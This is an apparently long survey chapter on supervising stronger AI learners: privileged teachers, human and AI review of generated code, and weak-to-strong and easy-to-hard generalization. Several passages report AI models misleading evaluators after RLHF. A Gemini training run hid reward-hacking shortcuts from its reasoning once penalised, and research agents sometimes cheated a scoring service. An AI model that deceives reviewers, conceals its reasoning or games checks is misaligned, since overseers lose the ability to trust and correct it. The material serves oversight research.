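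The method loses DAgger's guarantee, because once the expert takes over, the run soon reaches states the learner would not reach on its own. The method also uses tests to discard every run in which the expert failed, so the hardest states still have no labels. In practice, training on an even mixture of about 1,900 shared runs and ordinary expert runs worked better than training on 2,000 expert runs. The larger learner fixed 23 more of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a relative gain of 13%, and the smaller learner had a relative gain of 14%.

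Some runs passed the tests even though the agent had read the same files over and over, and keeping these runs in the training data lowered the larger learner's score from 40.0% to 36.4%. Nearly all the benefit disappeared when the learner also trained on its own part of the successful runs.

### Teachers that see the answer

Often there is no stronger model to teach the learner. Engineers can then make a teacher by giving a copy of the learner the reference solution, as Wang and colleagues did. This kind of privileged expert is easy to make because many collections of problems come with solutions.

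The teacher's advice can mislead for a reason related to the imitation gap. The teacher has information about where the argument is going, so it may give a high probability to the final result before the text supports it. A learner that copies this is learning to guess, even though the result is correct. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example of a model trained this way that cited a "reference solution" it had never received.

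Unlike the learner in the four-doors case, who can do nothing to reveal the prize, a math learner can often work out the result. The token the teacher recommends is bad advice only because it comes a page too early.

Having the solution doesn't guarantee good teaching either. Zhang measured how often a teacher given the solution produced at least one correct answer in four tries. It did so for 90.18% of problems with solutions shorter than 128 tokens, but only 9.09% of those with solutions of 768 to 1,024 tokens. Harder problems tend to have longer solutions, which must explain some of this fall. But for longer solutions, teachers that saw the whole text also did worse than teachers that saw only the first half, by as much as 9.1 points.

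Zhang's remedy combines the two. If h(v) is the probability of token v from a teacher that sees half the solution, and f(v) the probability from one that sees all of it, the learner's target is proportional to

h(v)^(1−λ) × f(v)^λ,

with λ usually between 0 and 1. Suppose the half-informed teacher gives a 2% chance to stating the result immediately and 98% to writing the next step, while the fully informed teacher gives 50% to each. With λ at 0.6, the target gives the jump about 17%. The learner still gets a hint about the direction but much less encouragement to skip the work.

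On seven tests in mathematics, coding, science and medicine, this target averaged 70.3%, compared with 67.9% for the fully informed teacher and 65.2% for the half-informed one. The number of answers with suspicious shortcuts, averaged over training, fell from 12.95 to 7.52. The two mathematics scores match different values of λ in Zhang's comparison, so the gain might be smaller with a single value. All the tests used one model and answers of at most 1,024 tokens.

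A privileged teacher can also be misled by the learner's mistakes. Song and Zheng describe a study in which the teacher received a close-up of part of an image the learner had misread. As the researchers left more of the learner's faulty reasoning in the text, the teacher's preference shifted from the correct answer to the learner's wrong one.

### What this suggests about human experts

None of these studies tested people, who may not have the same weakness. A language model's next token depends on all the preceding text, including the errors, whereas a person can put a bad draft aside and think about the problem afresh. But people are also influenced by other people's reasoning, and a reviewer with limited time may not start over.

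Researchers could easily make the same measurement with experts. They would give the experts the learner's half-finished work, ask them to complete it, and compare the results with what the experts achieve from scratch and what the learner achieves alone. If the experts' lead mostly disappears when they start from the learner's work, their credentials are a poor guide to the value of their corrections. The study would need far fewer cases than training, but someone would have to know which final results were right.

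Lauffer and colleagues suggest that human experts could also take over their agents' runs. A programmer needs much longer to finish a task than to suggest the next step, but finishing it shows whether the correction worked. When a person's judgment is in doubt, a few finished tasks might be more useful than many unchecked labels.

The repair is harder to transfer to people. Each step of Zhang and colleagues' teacher training used 2,048 continuations, and a computer checked the final answer of each. People learn from far fewer examples, as the grandmasters did from AlphaZero's puzzles, but they too need reliable feedback. If the only feedback is another person's opinion, an expert can practice for years and become more confident without becoming more accurate.

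Where automatic checks exist, engineers can also use them to reward the learner directly, without a teacher. Teachers can still be useful when direct rewards help little. In Li and colleagues' study, direct rewards on a smaller set of 293 tasks improved the learners by half a point or less, because a learner that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. But Zhang and colleagues didn't show that adapting a teacher works better than spending the same computation on rewarding the learner. They also didn't test whether a teacher that has learned to recover on problems with known answers gives better advice on problems without known answers, where developers would most need its judgment.

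## Human review of AI-written software with AI critics

A computer can grade a language model's work on a math problem that has a known answer. Most requests for software come with no such answer, so a person has to decide whether an AI-written program is good enough. That person often couldn't have written the program and may not have time to read all of it.

### Judging a result instead of supplying an action

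A reviewer of AI-written software only has to decide whether the finished program is acceptable, whereas DAgger's expert has to name the right action in every state the learner reaches. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues note in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that people usually find it faster and easier to evaluate an AI system's output than to demonstrate an ideal one. Developers of chat models rely on this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of outputs, a network called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training then makes outputs with high predicted ratings more likely.

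A reviewer doesn't need the quick reactions that the drone pilot and the driver needed, and also needs less skill. Someone who couldn't write a sorting program can still see whether a list is in alphabetical order, and a single input that produces a wrong result is enough to reject the program.

Approving a program is harder, because the reviewer has to rule out every serious flaw, including kinds they have never seen. They also have to know what the correct results are, which for payroll software means knowing the tax rules. A verdict on a whole program, like the result of a Go game, gives little indication of which step was wrong.

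When the labels are verdicts, the label error rate η includes both correct results that reviewers reject and wrong results that they accept. Accepting wrong results is especially harmful in RLHF because training then makes similar results more common.

### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured this effect with two small language models (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs for difficult algorithm problems. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

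The 35 people who judged answers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and had three minutes per question. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments and the other on general ratings of chatbots. They didn't have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reasonably approximated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

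| | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after RLHF | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from similar judgments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, reward from general ratings | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after RLHF, although the outputs were hardly more correct. In the first row, they did worse than chance after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on programs after it, so they hadn't become lazy.

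The question-answering model had learned to argue more consistently and to invent more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which its wrong programs often passed. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program had passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but usually failed an evaluator's first test.

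The flawed rewards seem to be the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded outputs for being correct, more outputs were correct, and the remaining wrong ones misled people far less often.

A made-up example shows how η can rise even if reviewers judge every program as they did before. Suppose they accept 10% of programs with obvious bugs and 80% of programs with subtle ones. If 28% of the wrong programs have subtle bugs, reviewers accept 29.6% of all wrong programs, as in the table. If training removes mainly the obvious bugs and the subtle share rises to 54%, they accept about 48%. So an error rate measured before training can be much lower than the rate afterward.

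The time limits probably made the effect larger. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take about 15 minutes to read, but the evaluators had only three minutes. The models were also far weaker than current ones, and nobody helped the evaluators.

### Shortcuts that disappeared from the written reasoning

A reviewer who can see how a program was written may notice things that aren't apparent from the code. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model may state there that it will take a shortcut, such as having the program print the results the tests expect without computing them.

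Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

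Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% increase in signs reflects an equal increase in shortcuts. It would then have mentioned 89 shortcuts and left out 11 at the start, compared with 80 mentioned and 46 left out at the end. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while shortcuts became more common.

The penalty applied only when the model both took a shortcut and wrote about it. The model could avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut, but it could also leave out the mention and keep any reward the shortcut brought. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in mentions.

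HG-DAgger has a similar limit, since its driver can't correct a danger they don't notice. But braking for black ice doesn't make it harder to see, whereas here the correction made later shortcuts harder to see. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Engineers can still read the reasoning and fix whichever test a shortcut exploited.

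### Training a critic on inserted bugs

Another way to help reviewers is to give them a second AI system that looks for faults. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to do this. It reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer, and explains what is wrong with each.

To train a critic, someone has to judge whether its criticisms are right, which can be as hard as judging the program. The team got around this by having people put the bugs in:

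1. A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had caught it in a review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The same contractor ranks three AI critiques of the altered code alongside their own description of the bug.
4. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning makes highly ranked critiques more likely.

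The contractor in step 3 knows where at least one real bug is, so they can easily tell whether a critique found it. On unaltered code, contractors agreed less about which critiques were better, and critics trained only on such code did much worse.

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors from the group that rated ChatGPT's outputs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did, and even ordinary ChatGPT caught more. Raters who didn't know the source preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. For mistakes a model had made itself, raters preferred AI critiques in 63% of cases.

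The contractors wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved. McAleese and colleagues think some people could outperform the critic, but they consider the contractors representative of the people whose ratings trained ChatGPT.

The critic also invented faults much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims and trivial complaints. The team therefore generated 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

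reward model's score + k × number of passages criticized,

where k sets how strongly the choice favors long critiques. They don't know which setting would produce the best training labels.

In another test, contractors started from the critic's comments and could keep, edit or delete them. The resulting reviews were much more thorough than those of people working alone. They were no more thorough than the critic's own reviews, but contained fewer invented faults. Contractors deleted comments more often than they added their own, so they mainly filtered the critic's claims.

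CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer with its critique, and in 24% of cases they found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. When second raters checked "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. Part of this difference comes from selection, since the contractors with critiques saw only answers that the critic had flagged, but the critiques still directed them to mistakes that the first raters had missed.

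People had thought of all the inserted bugs and could explain them, so the test couldn't measure how well the critic finds flaws that no contractor would understand. The programs were also short. McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on the assisted ratings to see whether it wrote better code, and they warn that a critic could introduce consistent errors of its own.

### Finding a flaw, reporting it and confirming it

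A critic prevents a bad approval only if it finds and reports the flaw and the reviewer can confirm that the flaw is real. Suppose 10 of 100 programs have a serious bug, and the reviewer approves every program unless the critic reports a bug. The critic finds 80% of the bugs and reports 90% of those it finds, and the reviewer confirms 70% of those reports. Together they catch 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about half, of the bugs. The critic also falsely reports a serious bug in 20 of the sound programs, and the reviewer believes 30% of these reports.

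| | Bugs caught, out of 10 | Sound programs rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Critic and person as described | 5.0 | 6.0 | 11.0 |
| The same, but the critic finds every bug | 6.3 | 6.0 | 9.7 |
| The same as row two, but the person confirms 95% of real faults and believes 5% of invented ones | 6.8 | 1.0 | 4.2 |

These numbers are invented, and a missed bug usually does more harm than a rejected program. But the example shows that a much better critic may hardly improve the labels if the person can't tell its true claims from its false ones.

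AI critics find some kinds of flaws more often than others. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small tests with one bug in each of five Python functions. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a mistake about leap years, in every run. When the bugs depended on knowledge that the code didn't contain, four AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. If a contract says to round a fee down and the program rounds it up, the code looks fine to any reviewer who hasn't read the contract. A more capable critic would have the same trouble without the contract.

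Training could also teach a critic to leave out real flaws that are hard to explain, because the contractors who rank its critiques may be unable to check obscure claims. McAleese and colleagues didn't test for this, but they found that CriticGPT, without the search for longer critiques, was sometimes less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT, partly because it made fewer but more accurate claims. An AI critic might also withhold a flaw deliberately. Researchers have proposed structured debate between models (covered in a later section), partly to give a second model a reason to report the flaw.

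Recent studies suggest that confirmation is often the weak point. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time. The reviews changed where the developers looked and may have drawn some of their attention from serious problems to minor ones.

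Developers also reject most of what AI reviewers suggest. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), they adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. When they adopted an AI agent's suggestion, the code tended to grow longer and more complex. These rates don't show how many of the rejected suggestions were wrong, since developers may have ignored good ones.

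Presenting an AI agent's work more clearly can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small errors that had large effects when they saw the usual list of the agent's steps and summaries. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully change.

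These studies used different tasks and AI systems, and newer critics probably find more bugs. Still, the evidence gives little reason to assume that an AI critic makes a human reviewer reliable, especially about serious flaws.

### When the work takes a day or more

The programs in Wen and colleagues' study were short enough to judge in ten minutes. The evaluation organization METR estimates the time horizon of current AI systems, which is the length of task a system completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the longest time horizon for public models at 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025.

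A ten-minute review is about 0.6% of 27 hours. Kinniment and colleagues also report that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, 27 hours would grow to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks, and a reviewer with a fixed amount of time would check a tenth as large a share of each piece of work.

The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, so METR can tell which attempts succeeded. A reviewer without such a check would have to work out which attempts at equally long tasks were wrong, and about half of them would be.

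The exact figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that plausible errors in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so this one could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is much messier than METR's tasks. At an 80% success rate, Naam's estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

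Even if Naam is right, people already leave agents running longer than they can watch them. *Atlas* (2026) draws on interviews with 12 researchers and engineers whose agent runs lasted from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. They had trouble working out how an agent's output related to their research goal. One kept the goals in a file that the agent had to consult at every review. Another had the agent draw a map of the session with clickable decision points.

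Checking and repairing AI-written code sometimes takes more effort than the AI saved, according to software practitioners cited in *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026). *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) reports that much of the checking is still manual and proposes that agents prepare whatever makes their work easiest to judge. This might be a short note on how a data-processing program handled missing values or, for a website, the page itself.

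*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) suggests leaving line-by-line checks to automated tests and similar tools so people can concentrate on the overall design. People can also make some judgments before the work starts. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) began supervising their agents while configuring them and planning the task. A plan, like a formal statement in mathematics, is much shorter than the work that follows. But nobody can prove that a large program does everything its users want, so approving the plan doesn't ensure that the result is good.

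*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system that picks out an agent's consequential decisions and links each one to evidence from the run. If an agent dropped a tenth of the data before an analysis, the person could see that choice and the code that carried it out without reading the whole record. This is a sensible use of limited attention if the system selects the right decisions. But the person can't correct a decision the system leaves out, and an agent trained on the person's verdicts could learn to make its worst choices in ways the system misses, much as Google's model stopped mentioning its shortcuts.

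AI systems also seem less reliable as judges when no automatic check exists. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI critics may therefore be weakest on work that human reviewers have the fewest other ways to check.

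## Strong models trained on a weak supervisor's labels

If neither a reviewer nor an AI critic can reliably tell good work from bad, some of the labels used in training will be wrong. A model trained on those labels may still be more accurate than they are. Someone who learns algebra from a textbook with a few misprints usually learns it correctly, because the misprints don't fit the rest of what they know. A large language model likewise already knows a great deal from pretraining on large amounts of text, so the labels may only have to indicate which task people want done.

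### Measuring how far a learner surpasses its supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI with a small model standing in for the human:

1. They trained a small language model on correct labels for some task. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labeled new examples, and a larger model trained on those labels, mistakes included.
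3. For comparison, they trained the larger model on correct labels instead. Its score is the ceiling.

Weak-to-strong generalization means that the learner from step 2 does better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues measure it by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (learner's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the strong model trained on true labels answers 90%, and the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels answers 75%. Training on the supervisor's labels recovers 15 points of the 30-point gap between the supervisor and the model trained on true labels, so the PGR is 0.5.

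In this example the label error rate η is 40%, but the learner is wrong only 25% of the time. If each question has two possible answers, a learner that rejects a wrong label gives the right answer. Let b be the share of all questions on which it rejects a wrong label, and a the share on which it rejects a correct one. Its error rate is then η + a − b, so b exceeds a by 15 points here. The earlier bound of ε + η covers the worst case, in which the learner is wrong every time it disagrees with a label. Weak-to-strong generalization requires most of the learner's disagreements to be with wrong labels.

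The PGR can be good even if the labels didn't help. If the strong model in the example had already scored 75% with no training on the task, the supervisor's labels would have added nothing, but the PGR would be 0.5. In some of the chess tests below, learners with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no training on the puzzles.

### The results from 2023

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with roughly ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The language tasks were 22 standard sets of questions with two possible answers, on subjects such as science, ethics and the sentiment of a text. In chess, the model had to find the first move of a puzzle's solution. In reward modeling, it had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses a person would prefer.

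| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest learners | A confidence term in the loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models were closer in size | Training a chain of models, each labeling for the next larger one |
| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the responses without the preference labels, which added 10 to 20 points |

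Results were worst on reward modeling, the task closest to how developers train chatbots on human ratings. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback will probably work poorly for models much more capable than people.

The confidence term had the largest effect. It makes the learner train partly toward its own best guess, with the target

(1 − α) × (supervisor's probability) + α × (learner's own guess, rounded to 0 or 1).

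For the largest learners, α rose from 0 to 0.75 early in training. Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 0.3 probability of being true and the learner gives it 0.8, which rounds to 1. Ordinary training would pull the learner down toward 0.3. With the confidence term, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training barely changes the learner's estimate. With the smallest supervisor and the largest learner, the confidence term raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made smaller learners slightly worse, which makes sense because it reinforces a learner's mistakes as readily as its correct guesses.

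When the supervisor was much weaker than the learner, the learner's accuracy often rose and then fell during training as it picked up the supervisor's errors, sometimes before it had seen all the examples once. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have recovered 10 points more than stopping when the learner best matched the weak labels, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found the same rise and fall in a simple network that they could analyze mathematically. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes that the strong model shouldn't train for too long, and adds that the supervisor's confidence has to match its accuracy.

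*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a model that scores 60% can reach 75% by training on the labels of one that scores 70%. It attributes the gain to each model having knowledge the other lacks. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that such a gain is possible in a simplified setting, where the learner gets the easy features of the task from its supervisor and the hard ones from its own pretraining.

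### Scattered mistakes and consistent ones

Two supervisors with the same label error rate, η, can produce very different learners. Suppose a task has five equally common kinds of question, each with two possible answers, and the learner sees 101 labeled examples of each kind and adopts the majority answer for that kind. If the supervisor makes random mistakes on 40% of questions, the learner will be right about 98% of the time, and more labels would improve its accuracy. If the supervisor is instead always right about three of the kinds and always wrong about the other two, η is still 40%, but the learner will be wrong 40% of the time however many labels it sees, because all the labels for those two kinds agree on the wrong answer.

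Burns and colleagues tested this with science questions. They first built supervisors whose answers the learner could reproduce exactly, and the learner hardly improved on them. They then made labels with the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random, and the learner was much more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random errors to the labels of one reproducible supervisor. The learner recovered to about that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had filtered out the random errors and kept the consistent ones.

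People's mistakes are often consistent. The evaluators in the last section who were fooled by tangled code were probably fooled by similar things each time, and a learner can pick up such a pattern as if it were part of the task.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a more general version for learners whose output depends linearly on their labels. Only the part of a supervisor's error that the learner can represent affects the learner, because training filters out the rest. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both of two cases, but the learner's error is 3 when the largest part of the supervisors' error is something the learner can't represent, and 6 otherwise.

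They also prove that no amount of unlabeled data can show which case applies. In another example, two situations look identical without correct labels, but a learner trained on the supervisor's labels ends up better than the supervisor in one and worse in the other. A limited number of correct labels can tell the situations apart. The number needed to choose how much to rely on each supervisor depends on how many supervisors there are and how their errors overlap, not on the size of the learner. The proofs don't cover the usual way of training large language models, which isn't linear in this sense. But they suggest that if experts can label only a few cases with great care, one good use of those labels is to find out which cheaper supervisors to trust.

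### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Burns and colleagues acknowledge two main differences between their experiments and people supervising a more capable AI. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, because they train on so much human writing. The strong models in the experiments had no such practice at predicting the small models that supervised them, and larger strong models copied their supervisors' mistakes less.

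To see what happens when copying is easy, the team added a sentence stating the supervisor's label to each question. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. This is an extreme test, since the learner could copy the label straight from the question, but it shows that the good results depended on the supervisor's errors being hard to predict.

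The second difference is that the models' pretraining data contained human answers to questions much like those in the tests. Knowledge that no person has written down may be harder to draw out. An experiment with images gives some reassurance, because the system being trained had first learned from pictures without any labels. It was then trained on labels from an old image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time, and it reached 64.2% accuracy. Training it on correct labels gave 74.9%, so with the classifier's labels it recovered about 42% of the gap between 56.6% and 74.9%.

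These tests also differ from interactive correction in that each example was separate, so a wrong answer never affected the next question. When an agent takes hundreds of steps, one error by the supervisor can lead it through a series of unfamiliar states. The supervisor here is weaker than the agent, and Song and Zheng point out that even a teacher stronger than its learner can mislead the learner in such states.

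### Training only on cases people can judge

Another approach is to have people label only the cases they can judge and rely on the learner to apply what it learns to harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. The training labels then contain almost no errors, but the learner gets no guidance on the cases people would have judged wrongly.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested it on school science, university-level science and mathematics, trivia and arithmetic word problems. They compared three scores on hard questions, from a model trained on easy questions, one trained on hard questions, and one with no training on the task. Their measure is

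(easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained),

which avoids the weakness of PGR by starting from what the model can already do. In the main tests it was usually between 70% and 100%, often with only eight or ten example questions.

Training on easy questions sometimes gave better results on hard questions than training on hard ones did. For a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations, easy questions were the better training data once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. Those are plausible error rates for people labeling specialized questions.

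The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. For university-level questions, training on eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade science 57%. In chess, Burns and colleagues found that models trained on easy puzzles improved on somewhat harder ones, but on the hardest they did no better than with no training, and sometimes slightly worse.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, dispute the optimistic view. They rated the difficulty of questions in six datasets by how well thousands of language models had answered them, sorted each dataset into ten difficulty levels, and trained models on one level at a time. The training carried over best to neighboring levels. It helped less on more distant levels, where some models did worse than before training.

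They also found that the questions people consider hard are mostly not the ones models find hard. This may explain part of the disagreement, because a set of questions that is easy for people probably contains many that are hard for models. Hase and colleagues' models may therefore have trained on more varied questions than the label "easy" implies. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because Hase and colleagues got similar results with one model-based measure of difficulty. The training method matters too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that after training on easier problems, models improved on harder ones with every method tested except plain imitation of the answers.

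Better scores on these tests can't remove a deeper problem. On cases that people judge correctly, the labels fit "give the true answer" and "give the answer a person would give" equally well. The two rules differ only on harder cases, where the person would be wrong and nobody can check. Hase and colleagues could measure success only because someone already knew the answers to their hard questions, and they say their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems.

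### Using the model's own knowledge

Some researchers have tried to do without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, and tests it on a task at which pretrained models are far better than people. Five human annotators were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on this task, and examples with their labels did not bring out the model's full ability.

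The method works only if the desired concept is already natural to the model. In a test designed to make it fail, the "better" poem in each pair was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, and the method could not identify that criterion.

Unsupervised elicitation can also find the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several unsupervised methods, along with easy-to-hard training, on deliberately difficult data. When political statements differed in both accuracy and political leaning, most methods sorted them by leaning even when instructed to judge accuracy. The other two tests used training sets in which nearly all the examples were correct or harmless, and questions with no objective answer. None of the methods was reliable on any of the three problems, and combining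 methods helped only somewhat.

The highest published recovery comes from a 2026 Anthropic study in which AI agents did the research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two people spent seven days tuning four earlier methods to predict which chatbot response people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that the agents' work cost about $18,000.

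One of the agents' better methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong. The estimate is based on the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's prediction, and whether that prediction stays the same when the question is reworded. The method then combines the label with the strong model's prediction, trains the learner on the result, and repeats the process with the learner's new predictions.

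These scores are hard to carry over to a task that nobody can judge, because the agents could submit their predictions as often as they liked to a service that scored them against the correct labels. They sometimes used it to cheat, for example by changing one answer and checking whether the score rose. The best method also worked on new sets of mathematics and programming problems, but another worked only on the mathematics. When the team tried the method just described on a much larger production model, the gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The team suspects it asked the model for its opinion too crudely.

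As of late 2026, researchers know that a strong model can recover nearly all of the gap on some tasks. But they don't have a method that does so reliably, or a way to tell without correct labels whether a method has worked.

### Experts whose answers were wrong

Human labels are already unreliable for some expert work. Hase and colleagues cite research in which people who had or were pursuing physics doctorates got up to 40% of some specialized problems wrong. Mistakes can also remain when the expert has chosen the problem.

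*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. Many contributors adapted theirs from one of their own recent papers, so few people were better placed to get the answer right.

When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the problems, the team at first marked several of its answers wrong. They then went back to the contributors, who found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with the model. The model's final score was 49 out of 50. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert regrading also exposed faulty evaluations in leading physics benchmarks.

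If developers had used the original solutions as training labels, they would have penalized the model for correct answers. Three wrong solutions out of 50 would put η at 6%, enough to cancel DAgger's advantage in the first section's example.

The physicists could correct their solutions once they had a reason to look again. Every answer was a number or a list of numbers that nobody could easily guess, so a disagreement meant somebody had made a mistake, and an expert could find it by going through the calculation. Chandra and colleagues' experience suggests spending experts' time first on the cases where the learner disagrees with its labels. But experts would also need to check some cases where the two agree, because the learner may have copied its supervisor's mistake.

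## Amplification and debate as aids to human judgment

The physicists who found errors in their own solutions could follow every step of the calculation once they knew something was wrong. An expert may not be able to follow a learner's steps when the learner works in a way no person would. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raises this problem in *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*. A person and an AI may take different kinds of paths through the same video game, and the person may find it hard to follow a path like the AI's.

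The learner may also be unable to copy the person. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines someone who stacks blocks in three seconds, though the pile collapses 5% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures. If training rewards the robot for matching the person, it does best by failing every time, because a collapse matches what the person does 5% of the time and a slow success never does.

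### Meeting halfway

In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that the person should do the task in a way the learner can copy. The procedure is a game with three players:

- Hugh, the human, must always complete the task. Within that limit, he tries to make his work look like the learner's.
- Arthur, the learner, tries to make its work look like Hugh's.
- Eva, a second AI system, guesses which of them produced each piece of work.

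With the blocks, Eva would soon learn that only Hugh finishes in three seconds. Hugh would then slow down to ten seconds, and Arthur could match a successful attempt. In Christiano's own example, a video game, the human sometimes collects a star that the learner can't reach. Eva learns the rule "if it collects a star, it's human", so Hugh stops collecting stars and shows how to score well without them. Messikommer and colleagues' drone training made a similar adjustment by penalizing a computed expert for acting in ways the learner couldn't predict.

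The result is limited to what both players can do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they have no common way of moving, although each can move. Christiano proposes to address this by giving the person AI assistants. In the video game, Hugh might control a character that carries out instructions such as "move to point X", which would make his paths look less human. With such assistants, the person may also demonstrate things that no unaided person could.

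### Amplification

Iterated amplification makes the learner itself the assistant. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*:

1. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer alone and breaks it into easier subquestions.
2. Copies of the current learner answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
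4. The learner trains to give that answer directly.
5. The procedure repeats with the improved learner.

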